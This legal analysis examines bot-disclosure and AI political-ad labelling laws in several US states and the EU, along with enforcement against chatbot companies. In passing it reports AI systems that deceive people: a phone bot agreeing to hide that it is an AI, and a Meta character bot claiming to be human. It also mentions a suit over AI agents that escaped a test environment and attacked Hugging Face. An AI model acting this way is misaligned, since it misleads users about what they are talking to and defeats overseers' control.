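The law also didn't cover unpaid posts, which the Russian operatives had mostly relied on, and Maryland had no evidence that the operatives had bought advertisements on the newspapers' sites. Wilkinson concluded that the law failed even exacting scrutiny, so he didn't have to decide whether strict scrutiny applied.

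A state regulating AI should therefore put the duty to disclose on the campaign that uses the software. A company that supplies a language model to thousands of businesses earns very little from school bond elections and could easily forbid political uses rather than comply. The supplier differs somewhat from the newspapers because its model writes the words as well as carrying them, but it has much the same incentive to refuse political business.

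### Could a bot label unmask a person?

Lamo and Calo think the greatest threat to anonymity comes from enforcing a bot disclosure law. They imagine a Twitter account that posts eccentric criticism of local politicians. One politician, who is running for reelection, notices that the account keeps answering his followers with versions of the same complaint. He suspects a bot and reports it to a prosecutor. If the account is a bot, the prosecutor needs the operator's name to bring charges. If a person is writing the posts, she has to prove that she is human, and she may be unable to do so without revealing her identity. A politician could therefore use the law to find out who has been criticizing him.

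The usual reply is that a label reveals only the kind of speaker. The statement "I am an AI" gives no name or address, and nobody can use it to get the speaker fired. Lamo and Calo accept that identifying a bot as a bot differs from penalizing an anonymous speaker. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute also accepts that a label by itself doesn't reveal anyone's identity.

The Court has treated these two kinds of information separately before. Colorado required people collecting signatures for ballot initiatives to wear badges showing their names and whether they were paid or volunteers. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Court struck down the name requirement because collectors feared harassment by angry strangers. It did not rule on the requirement to show whether they were paid. A label disclosing that a message comes from an AI is more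 like a statement of paid status than like a name.

This is a good defense of the label, but it doesn't address Lamo and Calo's concern about the investigation. They noted in 2019 that a person suspected of being a bot could usually prove she was human by holding a conversation. They expected this to stop working as bots improved, and it has. Technical clues such as keystroke timing are unreliable too. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that they could flag people who dictate their posts because of a disability or hide their location for safety. An early draft of California's bot disclosure law would have given platforms 72 hours to investigate each reported account and decide whether to label or remove it. A cautious platform would probably have demanded identification or deleted the account.

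How much this matters depends on whom the law covers. The taxpayers' group has little anonymity to lose if campaign finance law already makes it register and put its name on its advertisements, but the lone critic on Twitter has a great deal. A legislature could protect her by requiring the label only from candidates and groups that already have to report their spending, though the law would then miss an individual who secretly runs a thousand accounts.

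The law could also borrow a safeguard from libel cases, which Lamo and Calo describe in another context. Before many courts will unmask an anonymous defendant, the person suing must try to notify the speaker, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the harm on each side. If a prosecutor had to show similar evidence that an account was automated, a politician's suspicion wouldn't be enough. Platforms or independent organizations could certify that an account belongs to a person without publishing her name, but Lamo and Calo point out that a prosecutor could ignore the certificate unless the law said otherwise.

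They also doubt that labels would do much to reduce some of the harm. A swarm of bots can push a slogan up the rankings or make a candidate look popular even if each account is labeled as automated, because most people see only the total. The state has a better argument for labels in one-to-one persuasion, where the voter sees the notice and can decide whether to keep talking.

### Labels on AI-made election videos

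States have passed far more laws about AI-made pictures and recordings of politicians than about political chatbots. By June 2026, more than 30 states had some law on AI-generated media in political advertising, most commonly one requiring a label, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Daxton Stewart, a lawyer and journalism professor, predicts in First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* that label requirements are the rules most likely to survive in court, because they resemble the sponsorship notices in *Buckley* and *Citizens United*. In the leading decision so far, the court ruled against a label requirement, though the law was unusually aggressive.

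California's AB 2839 banned deceptive AI-made or altered media that was likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in an election. Parody was legal only with a label. Christopher Kohls had made a mock campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice disparaged her own candidacy, and he sued along with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law in October 2024 and ruled for the plaintiffs in August 2025 in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

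Mendez found that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and he cited robocalls that had imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he applied strict scrutiny and thought the state had less restrictive options. It could have banned only false statements about when and how to vote, let only injured candidates sue, or paid for public education. He also pointed to fact-checking on social media, such as X's Community Notes, which would help with a public video but not with a private chat.

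The law also wasn't neutral, because it penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered her. It let anyone who received a deceptive video sue for damages, which in effect turned the audience's interest into a private claim against the speaker. Mendez thought this made the law worse, because almost anyone could act as a "censorship czar". A state that wants to regulate for listeners' benefit would be wise to leave the lawsuits to an official or to people who can show a real injury.

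The provisional order, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), quotes the law's requirement that the label's text be at least as large as the largest other text in the video. A label that size would have filled the screen on many of the plaintiffs' videos. Judge Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size rule, but he replied that the remaining law would make humorists label their work while people who set out to deceive would not have to.

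Mendez's choice of test matters more to other states than these problems with one badly designed label. California asked him to apply the exacting scrutiny used for campaign disclosures, but he answered that a law compelling noncommercial speech gets strict scrutiny even if its purpose is transparency. His answer is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's use of exacting scrutiny in *No on E*, or with *Citizens United*, which he cited for its distrust of government but not for its ruling on disclaimers. His reasoning is stronger for satirists than for campaigns, because a comedian who has to announce that a video is fake loses something that a candidate running a conventional attack ad doesn't. His order protects only the three plaintiffs, so it doesn't settle the matter even in California.

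A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to deal with deceptive election content posted by their users. Mendez struck down that law too, earlier in August 2025, without relying on the First Amendment. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that he found it in conflict with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. An appeal over this law was still under way in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, the case page of Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Kohls has also sued over a Minnesota law that bans political deepfakes outright. In January 2025, a federal judge there refused to block it while the case continued, partly because videos that Kohls had plainly marked as parody were unlikely to break it.

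### How many advertisements carried a label in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI in the 2026 midterms through October 11. Campaigns and their allies had spent more than $137 million on them, and over 70 percent of the videos did not disclose the use of AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

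Disclosure became less common as the campaign went on. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, from May, found disclaimers on 48 percent of the 33 advertisements identified by then. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found them on 31 percent of the 164 identified by early September. The true share was probably lower, because the researchers found some advertisements by searching for disclaimers, and unlabeled advertisements with subtle AI images are easy to miss.

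These figures don't measure how many campaigns broke the law. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and Kansas and Missouri don't require one either, although AI-made advertisements ran in both states (Higginbotham, 2026, *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*). The count also includes videos that used AI for harmless purposes, such as a stock shot of a handshake. By contrast, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech he never gave.

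Some campaigns seem to have ignored a legal duty to disclose their use of AI. In New York, an advertisement for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, showed AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani chatting in a park. According to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026), small text throughout the video said that Blakeman's campaign had paid for it, but nothing mentioned AI, although a New York law requires that disclosure. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint in August. Viewers were told who paid for the advertisement, which a state may require under *Citizens United*, but they could still have been misled about whether the conversation had happened.

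In Oregon, the secretary of state's office is investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who posted a series of AI-made videos while seeking the Republican nomination for a seat in Congress. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, calls him a test case for a two-year-old disclosure law. Neither investigation threatens anyone's anonymity, because both men campaigned under their own names. A bigger difficulty is that investigations are slow. When OPB reported on the Oregon one in July, voters had already cast their ballots in the primary, which Lockwood lost.

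## What bot disclosure laws require

California passed the first American bot disclosure law, SB 1001, in September 2018, largely because automated accounts had spread propaganda during the 2016 election. The law covers bots that sell things as well as bots that try to sway voters, but it may well not apply to Megan, because the legislature added several conditions in response to free speech objections. Later laws dropped some of those conditions, and they differ mostly in what triggers the duty to give notice.

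### SB 1001, part by part

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it illegal to use a bot to communicate with someone in California online while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about what the bot is communicating in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A prosecutor would have to prove each of these elements.

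Under the statute, an online account counts as a bot if it is automated and a person is behind almost none of what it posts or does. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, notes that this definition depends on how an account appears to other people, not on its software. It can therefore cover language models far more capable than anything legislators had seen in 2018. But "account" describes a Twitter profile better than a chat window on a dealer's website, so the dealer could dispute whether Megan has an account. He could also have an employee take over partway through each chat. Richard Schwartz, a lawyer, thinks a customer service account that works this way might not be a bot (*A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, ABTL, 2019).

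Intent to mislead people about the bot's identity is easier to show in Megan's case because the dealer gave the bot a woman's name. Still, a dealer who kept his supplier's default settings could say he never thought about it, and confusing customers by accident doesn't violate the statute.

The requirement of deception about content probably protects the dealer, because everything Megan wrote about the warranty was true. According to the essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the wording leaves unclear whether the statute has one intent requirement or two. If it has only one, concealing that Megan is software might be enough to meet it. Schwartz counts two, which fits the text better because the phrase about content would otherwise add nothing. The dealer would be at greater legal risk if Megan had claimed to have bought the same warranty for her own car.

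The person using the bot must also intend to encourage a sale or influence a vote. That covers the taxpayers' group if its software deceives people about the school bond. It leaves out a free companion chatbot and apparently a bot that asks for charitable donations, since a gift isn't a purchase. *I Smell a Bot* identifies another gap involving websites that make money from false news stories by attracting clicks and showing advertisements. Someone who runs bots for such a site could say he wanted traffic and didn't care how anybody voted.

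A person who uses a bot isn't liable under the statute if they disclose that it is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed" to inform the people the bot communicates with. The statute doesn't prescribe wording, type size or timing. Schwartz expects that the word "bot" in an account's name or biography would usually be enough.

SB 1001's prohibition covers bots on public-facing websites and apps of any size, including a small dealer's website. The most common mistake about the law is to read it as applying only on platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay and Schwartz both do. Schwartz concludes that bots on retail websites are unaffected. The statute defines an "online platform" as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States, but uses that term only in an exemption that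 relieves "service providers of online platforms", such as web hosts, of any duty. The prohibition itself refers to communicating "online", which the statute defines to include any public-facing website or app. *I Am Robot* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, also reads the threshold as part of the exemption.

SB 1001 doesn't name a penalty or specify who may sue. *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, expected California's attorney general to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. People who have lost money can also sue under that law for repayment or a court order, but Schwartz doubts that SB 1001 gives them a separate right to sue.

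### How the bill became narrower

Senator Robert Hertzberg's original bill covered bots on any subject. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), the March version defined a bot as software that imitates a person so well that a reasonable person can't tell it is software. It applied to anyone who used such software with "the intention of misleading" people and didn't disclose that they were using it. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly visitors would have had 72 hours to investigate reported bots.

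Business groups, including the state's Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association, opposed the bill. Opponents complained that the definition of a bot was too broad, and the committee thought "intention of misleading" needed to be clearer. In April Hertzberg agreed to amendments that arguably made the free speech problem worse. The new definition covered any account that was automated or "designed to mimic" a person's account. The law would also presume that anyone who didn't disclose a bot intended to mislead people, so the intent requirement would have done little to protect someone who ran a harmless bot without a label.

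The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked Hertzberg to withdraw the bill. In a letter that May, EFF (2018) gave examples of bots that had nothing to do with fraud or elections. One posted poetry without identifying itself, and another mocked people who couldn't resist arguing online, even with a bot. A label would spoil art that depends on leaving the audience unsure whether a person is behind an account. EFF argued that the bill would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because worries about fraud and election manipulation don't justify making artists identify their tools.

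Hertzberg's final bill, which the governor signed on September 28, applied only to bots used to influence a sale or a vote by knowingly deceiving people about the content of a message. It dropped the platforms' duties to investigate and label accounts. EFF called this a "crucial victory". The new definition of a bot excluded scheduled posts, vacation replies, and parody accounts written by people.

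In a post during the debate, EFF argued that mistaking a bot for a person isn't in itself a harm that justifies requiring labels by law. It accepted that labels might be justified for bots used on a large scale to sway an election, because such bots can make an opinion look more popular than it is.

That argument is persuasive about the poetry bot but less so about Megan. The customer mentioned his new baby while he thought he was talking to a person, and he might have been more guarded with a dealer's software. The mistake gave the dealer information that helped sell the warranty, even though Megan never lied about its terms.

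Because SB 1001 also requires deception about content, its commercial provision adds little to existing law. Schwartz points out that a seller who violates it has probably also committed fraud or negligent misrepresentation, if the customer reasonably relied on the deception. The law adds more in elections, because a voter would struggle to prove that a bot's lie caused a loss a court could compensate. But a state finds it harder to defend rules about political speech. *I Smell a Bot* suggests dropping the provision on votes and extending the commercial provision to bots that attract web traffic for profit.

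According to the comment, SB 1001 would probably still survive a constitutional challenge. The comment also notes that to claim the bot's words as his own speech, a defendant may have to admit that he controlled the bot, which would help the state prove that he meant to deceive people.

### AB 410, the attempt to widen the law

In 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, which would have extended the notice requirement well beyond sales and elections. The bill would have required bots to disclose that they were bots, answer truthfully when asked, and never try to mislead people about their identity.

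The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) gives an example of why a notice alone might not be enough. When WIRED tested Bland AI's customer service phone bot in a mock call from a dermatology office, the bot agreed to hide that it was an AI so that the patient wouldn't feel uncomfortable. The company could easily have programmed an opening notice, but making sure that a language model never claims to be human is harder, as the committee acknowledged, because its answers aren't entirely predictable.

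Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, opposed the bill. It preferred SB 1001's focus on deceptive bots and warned that whistleblowers might one day use bots to release information anonymously. It also objected that the bill's definition treated generative AI separately from accounts that were "not the result of a person", which might imply that the AI was a person. Wilson accepted amendments that put the duties on whoever used the bot. The amendments also limited the bill to bots that operate without human oversight and that a reasonable person "could believe" are human. An obviously artificial cartoon character in a video game would therefore need no notice.

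The committee thought the constitutional objections had become weaker since 2018. Older chatbots repeated answers that people had written, so restricting the chatbot was close to restricting those people, but a language model can produce sentences that nobody chose. The committee also noted that the bill didn't restrict what a bot could discuss. It argued that people have a strong interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human when they might reasonably be mistaken about it.

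The first argument is about speakers and doesn't address users' own right to receive the output. But a notice takes nothing away from users unless companies withdraw their bots to avoid giving it. The bill's breadth was a bigger problem, because it covered political and religious conversations, where it couldn't rely on *Zauderer*. The committee also conceded that some people shape a bot's messages so closely that these may be their own speech.

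AB 410 passed the Assembly in June 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on August 29 and the full Senate never voted on it. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) lists no later action. The trade group CCIA noted that the bill could carry over into 2026, but the bill had made no progress by June of that year.

### Sales software in Utah and Maine

Utah passed its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in 2024. A business using generative AI in activities that the state's consumer protection division oversees had to disclose the AI if a customer asked. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors and accountants, had to disclose it at the start, even if no one asked.

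The legislature narrowed both duties in 2025. A seller now has to tell customers whether they are dealing with a human or an AI only if they make a "clear and unambiguous" request to know. Licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those in which the AI collects health or financial data and gives advice that someone might rely on for an important decision. A business can avoid enforcement if its software discloses that it is an AI at the start and throughout the conversation.

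Under this law, Megan's customer gets no notice because he never asks. If he asked, "Are you a real person?", the dealer would have to make sure he got a truthful answer. If he asked whether Megan had children, the disclosure duty probably wouldn't apply, though inventing a family might violate Utah's general rules against deceiving consumers.

A separate 2025 Utah law sets a stronger rule for mental health chatbots. Suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is AI before a person first uses it, when the person returns after more than seven days, and whenever the person asks.

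Maine's law, which took effect in September 2025, fits the used car case much better. A business that uses a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with a consumer must clearly notify the consumer that they aren't dealing with a human if a reasonable consumer may be misled into thinking otherwise. The law would almost certainly cover a chat signed "Megan" that discusses a customer's baby, and nobody would have to prove what the dealer intended.

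### Companion chatbots in twelve states

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

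New York's law applies to software designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The operator must give notice at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day. It must also give notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The rule is the same for adults and children.

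California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, treats adults and children differently. An adult is entitled to notice only if a reasonable person "would be misled" into believing that the chatbot was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI, then remind them and suggest a break at least every three hours. The law also lets injured users sue. *Looking ahead to 2026*, a summary by the law firm Olshan, puts the minimum recovery at $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees.

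All twelve states require clear notice in at least some circumstances. Tobey and colleagues found that some require it only at the outset, while others require repeated or continuous notice in long conversations. Several have stricter rules for minors. Washington has the broadest rule against lying, requiring providers to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states require this only for minors.

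A law that requires a notice and also bans chatbots from claiming to be human could interfere with fiction. An adult who asks a chatbot to play a sea captain presumably wants the captain to say he was born in Boston. A court might read "expressly" narrowly, so that the ban doesn't cover statements both sides understand as part of a story. If it didn't, the company could argue that the state is censoring a character's lines without protecting anyone from deception.

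The laws also differ in which software they cover. Most apply to humanlike systems that sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska more broadly cover software that simulates human conversation. But every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes, so Megan would probably fall outside eleven of the twelve laws.

Legislatures have mostly passed notice rules for companion chatbots, although under the First Amendment a state can most easily compel a notice in a sales chat. They had good reasons, since they were responding to suicides and to children's attachment to chatbots. All twelve laws also require companies to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. But a court will ask what the notice itself contributes, and a referral to a crisis line may protect a suicidal user far more directly than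 another reminder that the chatbot is software.

California went beyond SB 243 on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors may use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), companies must determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Adults could therefore face restrictions designed for minors if a company doesn't want to check ages.

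### The main designs compared

The table includes AB 410, which never became law, and the European Union's rule for chatbots.

| Law | Who must give notice | What triggers the duty | How often | Who may sue or enforce | Penalty or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Anyone using a bot to seek a sale or vote | Intent to mislead about identity and to deceive about content | No set interval | Public prosecutors; people who lost money, under the Unfair Competition Law | Up to $2,500 per violation in public cases; repayment in private ones |
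| California AB 410 (not enacted) | Anyone using an autonomous bot | A reasonable person could think it is human | First message, and when asked | Public prosecutors | $1,000 per violation |
| Utah's general AI law, as amended | Sellers; licensed professionals | A clear request; for professionals, also a high-risk interaction | When asked; for high-risk services, at the start | Consumer protection division | Up to $2,500 per violation |
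| Utah's mental health chatbot law | Suppliers of these chatbots | Any use | Before first use, after a gap of more than seven days, and when asked | Consumer protection division | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | Businesses dealing with consumers | A reasonable consumer may be misled | No set interval | Attorney general; consumers who lost money or property | Up to $10,000 for intentional violations; consumers' losses |
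| New York companion law | Companion operators | Any use | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day |
| California SB 243 | Companion operators | Adults: a reasonable person would be misled. Known minors: any use | Adults: no set interval. Minors: every three hours | Injured users | At least $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Any use, unless the AI is obvious | By the first interaction | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher |

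### From intent to notice in every case

In commerce, a bot disclosure law is legally safest when it requires intent to deceive. A state that proves a seller used a bot to deceive customers may win at the first step of *Central Hudson*. But intent is hard to prove, and a prosecutor might need the seller's emails or instructions to the software. The requirement also doesn't cover careless sellers, who could leave customers just as mistaken as dishonest ones.

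A duty to answer when asked is easier to enforce, because an investigator can pose as a customer and ask. It also doesn't affect conversations in which the listener doesn't care whether it's a bot. But a customer who suspects nothing won't ask. Utah's approach could also make broader laws in other states harder to defend, since a company challenging one would cite Utah's as a less restrictive alternative.

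The reasonable-person test depends on what the audience would probably believe, which brings the law close to the reasoning in *Zauderer*. The test also helps the law under *NIFLA*, because a law that applies only where people are likely to be misled isn't aimed at a purely hypothetical harm. The state should still collect evidence. The committee that analyzed AB 410 cited a study of 1,000 people in which most couldn't distinguish a bot's social media posts from a human's.

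AB 410 would have applied if a reasonable person "could" think the bot was human. For adult users, SB 243 applies only if a reasonable person "would" be misled. A sales chatbot with no name or picture might meet the first standard but not the second. The reasonable-person test may also cover fewer bots as people come to expect software in a chat window, even though some customers will still be misled. Businesses that can't predict what a judge would decide will probably give notice to be safe.

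Requiring notice in every case removes that uncertainty, because an official only has to check whether the notice appeared. The notice also reaches unusually trusting users as well as typical ones. But the state then has to justify notifying people who already know they are talking to a bot. New York's reminder after three hours is hard to defend as a correction, because the user was told the same thing at the start. The state would probably have to defend the reminder as a way to reduce dependence, which is a weaker basis for a compelled notice than preventing deception.

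New York's rule is still less vulnerable to legal challenge than the Colorado social media warning that Judge Martínez blocked. It requires disclosure of a plain fact, with no claim about health, and it interrupts users much less often. California's law is legally safer as applied to adults because it requires notice only where confusion is likely, while its reminders go to minors. Maine's is probably the safest of the laws that don't require proof of intent, since it applies only to trade with consumers.

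### Europe's rule for chatbots

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. This doesn't apply if it would be obvious, given the context, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Disclosure is therefore the default in the EU, whereas Maine requires a business to give notice only if customers may be misled.

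This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers politics and companionship as well as sales. People must be informed by their first interaction, but the article doesn't require reminders every few hours. Under the Act's preamble, providers of systems also intended for children or people with disabilities should take those users' characteristics into account, so a company can't assume that what is obvious to an adult is obvious to a child.

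Article 50 also imposes duties that have no close equivalent in the American bot laws. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, though the requirement is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. Organizations that use emotion recognition must generally tell the people exposed to it. Providers must mark synthetic text, images and recordings in a form that machines can detect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply with the marking rule, but it did not propose changing the date for the chatbot notice.

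The chatbot duty applies to the provider, so the company that built Megan would normally have to include the notice in its product. Each dealer then doesn't have to work out the law, and the notice appears even if a careless dealer never changes the default settings. An American legislature that copied the rule would have a harder time defending it outside commerce. In Europe, a single short notice, with an exception for when it would tell people nothing new, has a good chance of passing the European Convention's proportionality test.

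## How bot disclosure laws have been enforced

No public case under California's SB 1001 seems to have surfaced since the law took effect in July 2019, although a small county court case could easily have gone unnoticed. In 2018 Davis Wright Tremaine thought the law's intent requirement would make violations harder to prove, but expected governments and individuals to try to enforce it anyway. Financier Worldwide's *Bot or not* (2025), an overview for businesses, warns of penalties of up to $2,500 per violation but mentions no one who has paid one.

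SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, lets injured users sue, but no publicly reported suit seems to rely on it. A suit that does may still exist, since Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI alone.

The record in Utah, Maine and New York is less clear. Officials there could resolve a complaint with a phone call or a private letter, so their laws may have been used without leaving a public trace.

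### What states have used instead

States have repeatedly taken action against chatbot companies, mostly under laws that don't mention AI. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, and an attorney general can enforce that prohibition against a chatbot company.

This approach predates SB 1001. In January 2019, the attorneys general of New York and Florida announced settlements with companies that had sold fake followers, likes and views on social media, according to Proskauer's *Get All of Your Bots in a Row* (2019). Fake followers are worth buying only if people think they are real, so these cases came close to punishing hidden identity without a bot disclosure law.

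Kentucky's 2026 suit against Character Technologies was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In the suit, Kentucky criticizes Character.AI's human-like design. This differs somewhat from accusing the company of hiding that its characters are software, because a teenager can know that and still become attached to one.

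Pennsylvania has acted against Character.AI too. According to a law firm's analysis described in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), the action is a landmark example of states pursuing AI products that pose as substitutes for licensed professionals. The Texas attorney general has investigated the company over allegedly deceptive mental health services for children, according to Mills's *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026). Only a person can hold a therapist's license, so a chatbot that claims to have one also implies that it is human. Licensing law can therefore apply to some chatbots that hide that they are AI, but only if they claim to belong to a licensed profession.

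On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Its claims include violations of the state's deceptive practices statute, negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That is four times the most California could recover per violation under SB 1001. Eleven days after Florida sued, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

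On October 14, 2026, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. The suits rely on state consumer protection laws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). The states say OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. OpenAI replied that its product has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break.

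The main allegations reported from Florida and the eight states don't include a claim that ChatGPT hid that it is an AI, though the complaints may contain smaller claims that the press didn't cover. Such a claim would be difficult to make, since people who open the app generally know that it is a chatbot. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports the closest allegation, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate human compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. Iowa's attorney general accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". A notice that ChatGPT is an AI would do little to address this, because the states object to how it treats people who already know.

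California, which has the oldest bot disclosure law (SB 1001), has also sued OpenAI, but not under that law. The cover of the Attorney General's *Complaint* cites the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance. The case is about AI agents that escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about whether OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Nobody in the case mistook software for a person, so the state had no obvious use for SB 1001.

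Advocacy groups have also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to act against companion apps. In January 2025, three organizations filed a complaint against Luka, the maker of Replika. They accused it of faking testimonials and exploiting vulnerable users to sell upgrades, according to Mills. Those allegations concern Luka's marketing, and Luka openly calls Replika an AI companion. The complaint only asks the FTC to investigate and doesn't show whether the agency agrees.

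The clearest claim that a company hid a bot's identity came from a private plaintiff. The mother in *Garcia* accused Character Technologies, under Florida's deceptive practices statute, of passing its characters off as real people. The case settled before she had to prove the claim.

### More to prove for the same penalty

SB 1001 is of limited use to prosecutors partly because they can usually win more easily under California's Unfair Competition Law. To sue the dealer who uses Megan under SB 1001, the state's attorney general would have to show that the dealer meant both to hide what Megan was and to deceive customers about what Megan told them. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can generally win by showing that a business practice was likely to deceive the public, whatever the business intended. Any penalty for violating SB 1001 would probably come from the Unfair Competition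 Law anyway, so adding an SB 1001 claim would require more proof without increasing the penalty.

Hidden identity alone might still be hard to punish under general law. The FTC's test for deception, which is typical, requires a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. Signing a sales chat "Megan" probably meets the first part. The dealer would argue that it wasn't material, because the customer wanted a warranty at a certain price and got one. The state would then need evidence that customers buy less, or reveal less about themselves, when they know they are talking to software. Under a law like Maine's, the state doesn't have to prove materiality, because the legislature has already decided that it matters whether customers know this.

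Older laws have also produced large settlements, which gives attorneys general with small staffs good reason to use them too. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the October suits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety.

### How little a company has to do to comply

A business can avoid liability under SB 1001 by giving notice that it is using a bot, a protection lawyers call a safe harbor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Is There Anybody Behind That Bot* (2019) points out that a business often can't tell which of its customers are in California, so it may need to give the notice to everyone. Companies giving the notice, even in states that don't require it, may therefore partly explain the lack of cases.

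There is some evidence that large companies disclose that their chatbots are AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) says that Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama identified themselves as AI before use, and calls such disclosure the industry standard. ChatGPT gave no such notice, but it always displayed a warning that its answers might be inaccurate. These are famous products whose makers had little to gain from passing them off as people, so the examples reveal little about sales software on a small dealer's website.

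A company can also qualify for the safe harbor even if its chatbot denies being an AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes a WIRED report on Meta's celebrity chatbots. The words "AI by Meta" appeared under each character's picture, along with a notice that AI generated the messages. But when WIRED asked the character Max, based on the chef Roy Choi, whether it was an AI, it answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!" and "No AI here". Meta replied that it labels its characters at the start of a chat and again under their names.

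SB 1001 would have covered Max only if he was selling something or discussing an election. Even then, the labels might well have protected Meta, because the statute doesn't address what a bot says after the disclosure. A prosecutor could argue that the labels weren't "clear" or "conspicuous", words the statute leaves undefined. Financier Worldwide suggests reading them in light of FTC guidance. One factor in that guidance is whether other parts of an advertisement draw attention away from a disclosure, as a flat denial from the chatbot surely does. AB 410 would have made this argument unnecessary by requiring bots to answer truthfully.

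### Victims who never find out

Consumer protection offices depend heavily on complaints. Customers can tell when they have received the wrong car, but those who never learn that Megan is software have no reason to complain about it, so more convincing bots will cause fewer complaints.

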